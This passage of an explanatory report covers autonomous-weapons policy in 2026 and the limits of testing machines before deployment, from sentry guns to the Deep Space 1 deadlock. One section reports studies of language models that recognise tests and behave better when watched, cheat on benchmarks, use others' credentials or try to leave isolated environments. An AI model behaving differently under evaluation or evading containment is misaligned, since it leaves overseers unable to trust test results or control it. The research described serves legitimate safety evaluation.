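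Several groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main group is supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks and fire only at "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. This includes a ship's anti-missile gun but not a sentry gun that automatically shoots at people, even with a supervisor beside it. The directive doesn't ban such a sentry gun, however, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

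The line between a group of targets and a type of target is also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether a person still chose the targets. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away by then, so the drones might have to search 314 square kilometres for vehicles that resemble the ones the commander meant to attack.

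Just Security says that some weapons could select targets on their own but don't because of policy. A limit set by policy is easy to remove in a crisis. The head of Anduril, an American defence company, said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision before its Altius drone attacks, although the drone can carry out the entire mission by itself.

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to review and update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text remains the public standard.

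### The expert text of September 2026

States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocol on mines set the self-destruct limits described earlier. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

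According to Tom's Hardware, the report concludes that compliance with the laws of war requires human judgment and control. States disagree on what that means. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that these words create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that interpretation, setting a boundary and pressing a button may be enough control.

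The group had worked on the principle, stated in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so any passage could change until the end. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The drone in the Swedish test attacked without such a check. Even with the requirement, much would have depended on what the person could see. The Patriot crews, for example, approved a strike on a friendly aircraft based on a symbol on a screen.

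### The Geneva conference

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, to decide what to do with the text. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Decisions need consensus, so a single state could block them.

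Early on Saturday, November 21, the conference agreed that the experts would spend two more years preparing an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the mandate, states are instead to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, as quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

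The Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on types of target, area, duration and scale, much like the caps described above, and would allow such weapons only where no civilians are present. The Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) bases the case on the fact that users don't know who or what the weapon will strike. A commander who doesn't know that can hardly judge whether the attack is lawful.

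The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asks for nearly the same. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. After the conference, the coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that the technology was already in use on battlefields and that delaying a binding treaty puts civilians at risk, Yeni Şafak reports.

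The United States prefers non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft under its plan. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) records that it had already proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021. It argues that existing law already applies to every attack, whatever the weapon, and that early bans might rule out machines that spare civilians. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian the American delegation had looked for a statement everyone could accept, while Russia's had deliberately wasted time.

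Russia has long held that existing international rules are sufficient. Meduza reported in 2018 that Moscow opposed a treaty but was ready to support a French and German proposal for a political declaration on the key role of humans. Reports conflict on whether France and Germany support binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 states that want a timetable for such rules, while RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists them among the states that opposed binding law.

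The argument about existing law is partly right. Anyone who deliberately sends an explosive drone to a civilian petrol station breaks the laws of war with or without a new treaty. But under those laws, whether an attack is legal depends mostly on what the commander knew and intended. A treaty could set limits on the weapon itself, and a government could check whether the weapon meets them before anyone uses it.

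A treaty banning weapons that target people would cover a sentry gun that fires automatically at intruders, but not the drone over Zaporizhzhia, which was reportedly looking for propane tanks when it killed three people. The Red Cross's additional restrictions would cover the drone attack, because it took place in a city full of civilians.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for landmines, where no single government could block stricter rules. Human Rights Watch proposed this after the 2021 conference failed, and its adviser Bonnie Docherty said in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty within 15 months. The rules would bind only the states that joined, however, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the landmine treaty.

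## How well behaviour can be predicted before deployment

Officials who approve weapons and engineers who launch probes rely mainly on tests. Showing that a machine fails rarely enough takes a very large number of successful trials, although a single failed trial proves that it can fail.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a sentry gun goes through *n* independent trials without a wrongful shot. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is therefore the solution of

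$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures a year at 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

The gun may be much better than these limits, but a reviewer who has only the test record can't tell. The base-rate example in the section on recognising threats needed a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. Testing for that rate would take three million trials, or 57 years at one trial every ten minutes, day and night.

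If the gun fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. Repairing the fault creates a new program, so strictly speaking the engineers' count starts again from zero.

Driverless cars have the same problem. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that Google's cars had by then driven more than two million kilometres in road tests. American roads see roughly one death per 160 million kilometres, so a car maker would need about 480 million kilometres without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Driverless fleets have since driven much further because they carry passengers every day, but a border gun may wait years for its first attacker. UNIDIR finds it hard to imagine what equivalent testing would look like for a weapon that learns to choose targets.

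### When the trials don't resemble the job

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the machine's future encounters, and in practice they almost never are. Suppose 2,970 of the gun's 3,000 clean trials took place in clear weather and 30 in fog. The 30 fog trials rule out only failure rates above about 10% in fog. If the gun is then used in a valley that is foggy half the time, it could fail in nearly 5% of all encounters, or almost 5,000 times a year instead of 100.

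Software that learns from examples can fail because of conditions engineers can identify, such as fog, but also because of differences nobody thought to record. ARI, an American policy group, gives the example of a program that learned from overhead images of Houston and would do poorly over Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. Such a program may still assign high confidence to its wrong answers.

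Damage and deception change the data that sensors provide. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes researchers who put tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign and got a Tesla to accelerate towards 85. It also gives the hypothetical example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. Soldiers could watch for that error if it had shown up in testing, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the machine until after it had fired.

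An average failure rate is almost useless for predicting how an autonomous gun will perform against an adversary. Suppose the gun fails in one situation out of 1,000, such as when a man crawls under a wet blanket. Random visitors rarely do that, but an attacker who discovers the weakness will bring a wet blanket every time, so the failure rate against him is 100%. Attackers look for situations that the testers left out.

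Ordinary conditions can also combine in ways that nobody tested. Twenty conditions that may each be present or absent, such as dusk, rain, a dirty lens or a low battery, have more than a million possible combinations. Fewer than a dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of conditions, but they can easily miss a failure that needs three particular conditions together. If each of the three is independently present a tenth of the time, that failure will occur in one encounter out of 1,000.

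Longer missions expose a system to more combinations of conditions. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, lists a mission's duration and geographic extent as a source of risk separate from inadequate testing, because a longer or wider mission can invalidate the assessment commanders made beforehand.

### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

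The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning there is no slack between steps, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

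His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators disbelieved some instruments because the readings did not fit their understanding of how the plant could behave. UNIDIR adds Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster as catastrophes that happened despite careful planning and several layers of backup.

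Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They argue that good management can prevent accidents, a view called high reliability theory. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, let people on the spot respond to surprises, and duplicate important parts. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. There had been many close calls, though supporters of high reliability theory can point out that there had been no accidental nuclear explosion.

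Neither record settles the dispute. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a long quiet period can't refute it, and some of the disasters fit it badly. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about its seals, and it broke apart. That looks more like bad management than an unforeseeable interaction. But aircraft carriers are a favourable case for the optimists, because their crews launch and land aircraft continually and learn from many small mistakes. The crew of a missile-warning system can't practise on real attacks.

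The two sides also disagree about backups. If one computer fails on one mission in 1,000, two independent ones should both fail on only one in a million. But if the device that switches between them fails on one mission in 10,000, the pair fails about ten times less often than a single computer but about 100 times more often than the designers calculated. A backup can also create a new kind of failure. On the NEAR spacecraft, a rule about switching computers removed the only limit on thruster firings.

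High reliability theory is less useful for a machine far from people than for an aircraft carrier. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among the operators is enough when the weapon works largely outside their control. Perrow's theory is still useful as design advice, although it goes too far in calling accidents inevitable. Designers can loosen the coupling between parts of the system, for example by adding a delay before each response, and can leave out backups for parts that rarely fail.

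### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control a spacecraft, Deep Space 1. One part of the program planned activities, a second (the Executive) carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team tested the program.

The most realistic test equipment was scarce and ran no faster than real time, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of these machines. The engineers therefore ran most of their tests on simple simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time, and saved the realistic equipment for testing the planned mission. They found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months.

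The team tested the planner with cases that covered every pair of parameter values. These tests uncovered most of the planner's known faults, but one problem found late depended on the combination of three values, namely the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation window, and the length of a turn. The team had also assumed in these tests that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The team then identified 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them, which revealed two more bugs.

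As the flight approached, the engineers increasingly chose to leave known bugs unfixed. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten, because there was no time to retest the altered program thoroughly. The engineers tried instead to plan the mission so that the remaining bugs would not matter.

The Remote Agent took control on Monday, May 17, at 11:04 a.m. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The Executive was stuck, though the spacecraft was healthy. The engineers used low-level commands to collect information, ended the experiment, and found the cause by late afternoon.

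Two tasks inside the Executive were waiting for each other. One of them ran in a loop:

1. It checked whether a new signal had arrived from the other task.
2. If none had, it went to sleep until the next one.
3. When it woke, it sent a signal of its own.

In flight, the other task's signal arrived after the first task had made its check but before it went to sleep. The first task missed the signal and slept, and the other task waited for an answer that never came. The fix is to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

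According to Nayak and colleagues, the same race between the tasks had ended without a deadlock thousands of times on the ground. Even 3,000 such races would be consistent with a deadlock rate as high as one in 1,000. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports more than 300 hours of testing on one realistic test system. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate could still have been as high as one deadlock per 100 hours, which would give an 18% chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight. Bad luck could therefore explain the failure. But Havelund and colleagues add that the timing of such tasks is very sensitive to the computer's surroundings, so the deadlock may have been more likely in space than on the ground, and one failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

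The engineers wrote a correction within hours, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. They let the uncorrected program run a new six-hour plan on Friday, with a procedure ready in case it got stuck again. The program achieved the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives.

### What checking every possibility found

Two years earlier, in 1997, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error by examining part of the Executive with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every situation that a simplified version of a program can reach, rather than running the program itself, and reports any situation that breaks a stated rule.

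Two tasks of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, so tests will try only a tiny fraction of them. But if only each task's progress matters, there are 21 × 21 = 441 situations, and a computer can examine them all. The variables in a real program multiply that number. The Ames models had 3,000 to 200,000 situations, and SPIN took at most 20 seconds to check each model.

The group first spent about 12 working weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN then found five errors, four of them caused by unlucky timing. One had the same pattern as the later deadlock, in which a signal could arrive after a task made its check but before it went to sleep. The code that failed in flight was in a different part of the Executive, and programmers had written it after the 1997 study ended.

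After the failure, the group tested whether its methods could have caught the error. On Friday afternoon some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these to colleagues without saying where they suspected the bug, and by Sunday morning the colleagues had built a model in which the checker found the deadlock. Everyone knew that a bug existed and that it involved communication between two processes, and several people recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise was not completely blind. It still shows that a checker can find in a weekend a bug that hundreds of hours of testing had missed, if somebody knows roughly where to look.

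Later teams adopted the method. *Mars Code* (2014) describes how one team used it to look for timing errors and deadlocks in a Mars rover's software.

### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification, such as model checking, proves that a stated rule holds in every situation in a model. The proof can be misleading for three reasons. The model may omit a detail that matters. Havelund and colleagues, for instance, replaced a counter that could rise forever with one that cycled through 0, 1 and 2, and had no proof that every error in the original program would still appear in the model. The rule may also be the wrong one, since a checker tests only the rules people thought to specify. Finally, the assumptions about the world outside the program may be false.

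Engineers might prove that a sentry gun never fires within a minute of receiving a correct password. The proof covers every order of events inside the software, but not a microphone clogged with sand or a visitor whose accent the speech software can't recognise.

Learned software is harder to predict because nobody wrote down its rules. In 2016, UNIDIR said that it was not possible to formally prove how such systems behave. Researchers have since proved narrow properties of some neural networks, such as that no tiny change to a given image alters its label. Such a proof does not show that the label is correct.

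### Language models that recognise tests

Testing a language model can change its behaviour. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model's text or internal activity shows that it has distinguished a test from ordinary use. A system doesn't need a mind to do this. The ordinary engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced emissions only during those tests.

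In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed those remarks and decreased when they added more, so some of the improvement may not carry over to deployment.

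*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises a 2025 case in which a model almost never misbehaved in tests, but did so more often when Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests. In the later Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing one pattern of such activity moderately increased misbehaviour, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, which matters because any interference with a model's internals might make it behave worse.

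Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 600 of 3,000 clean trials are then evidence about ordinary use. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, or from 100 failures a year to 500. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials would be evidence about ordinary use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that no finite set of such tests can distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that does so only when it detects a test.

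Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 23% of real ones.

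The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests with real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) likewise allows for errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it is being graded, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Developers therefore can't correct their results simply by adding a safety margin.

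Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. In November 2026, a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut cheating by the previous version only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative because the work took a couple of days. If the results hold up, a test that was informative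 about one version may be misleading about the next.

More realistic tests can help predict how a model will behave once deployed. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's everyday programming work and ran them in its test set-up. This separates clues in the task that it is a test from clues in the set-up. If a real task also looks like a test when a programmer assigns it, the model will probably treat it the same way in both places, so the test result will apply to real use. But researchers can miss cases where a model recognises a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

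OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with other AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these searches found models using other people's credentials and trying to leave an isolated environment. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the searches don't show how often a problem occurs in practice. They can show that a model is capable of something, which is often reason enough not to give it the tools it would need to do it.

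### What engineers can predict

Engineers can usually predict the limits of a machine's behaviour better than the behaviour itself. If a patrol robot carries three rounds and can't cross a fence, its owners can predict that it will fire at most three shots, all from its side of the fence, even though nobody can predict which visitor it will mistake for an attacker. That prediction holds even if the tests were unrealistic or the software detected that it was being tested. A runtime monitor gives a similar assurance, as long as the assumptions it relies on about brakes and position are correct.

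They can also learn a good deal from the first days of operation, when the machine is in its real surroundings. A machine with 100,000 encounters a year has about 274 a day. The table gives the chance of at least one failure within each period.

| True failure rate | First day | First week | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 85% | Over 99% |
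| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 17% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 10% |

A week of close supervision will probably expose a machine that fails once in 1,000 encounters, but not one that fails once in 10,000. It also reveals little about attackers, who may wait until the supervisors have left.

An autonomous sentry gun's first failure need not hurt anyone if operators disconnect the trigger for the first weeks and record when the gun would have fired, while soldiers do the guarding. This trial exposes the gun to real conditions, such as fog and passing farmers, but can't show how people or rival machines would react to a shot.

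OpenAI does something similar with language models by having a new model respond to real conversations with an older one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. A company that plans to run 10,000 similar tasks can expect about 25 such actions. It can't predict which tasks will involve them, and the estimate is less reliable if inconsistencies in the simulated tools reveal that the conversation isn't real.

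Early signs of trouble can appear before anything fails. In the Grok town of *Emergence World*, an agent threw the first punch within hours, days before the last agent died. On Deep Space 1, the planner began its first plan by searching in a different order than it had on the ground. The cause was harmless, but the spacecraft's list of asteroids differed from the one in the tests, so it was solving a problem nobody had tested. The engineers noticed because they were following the spacecraft's data around the clock.
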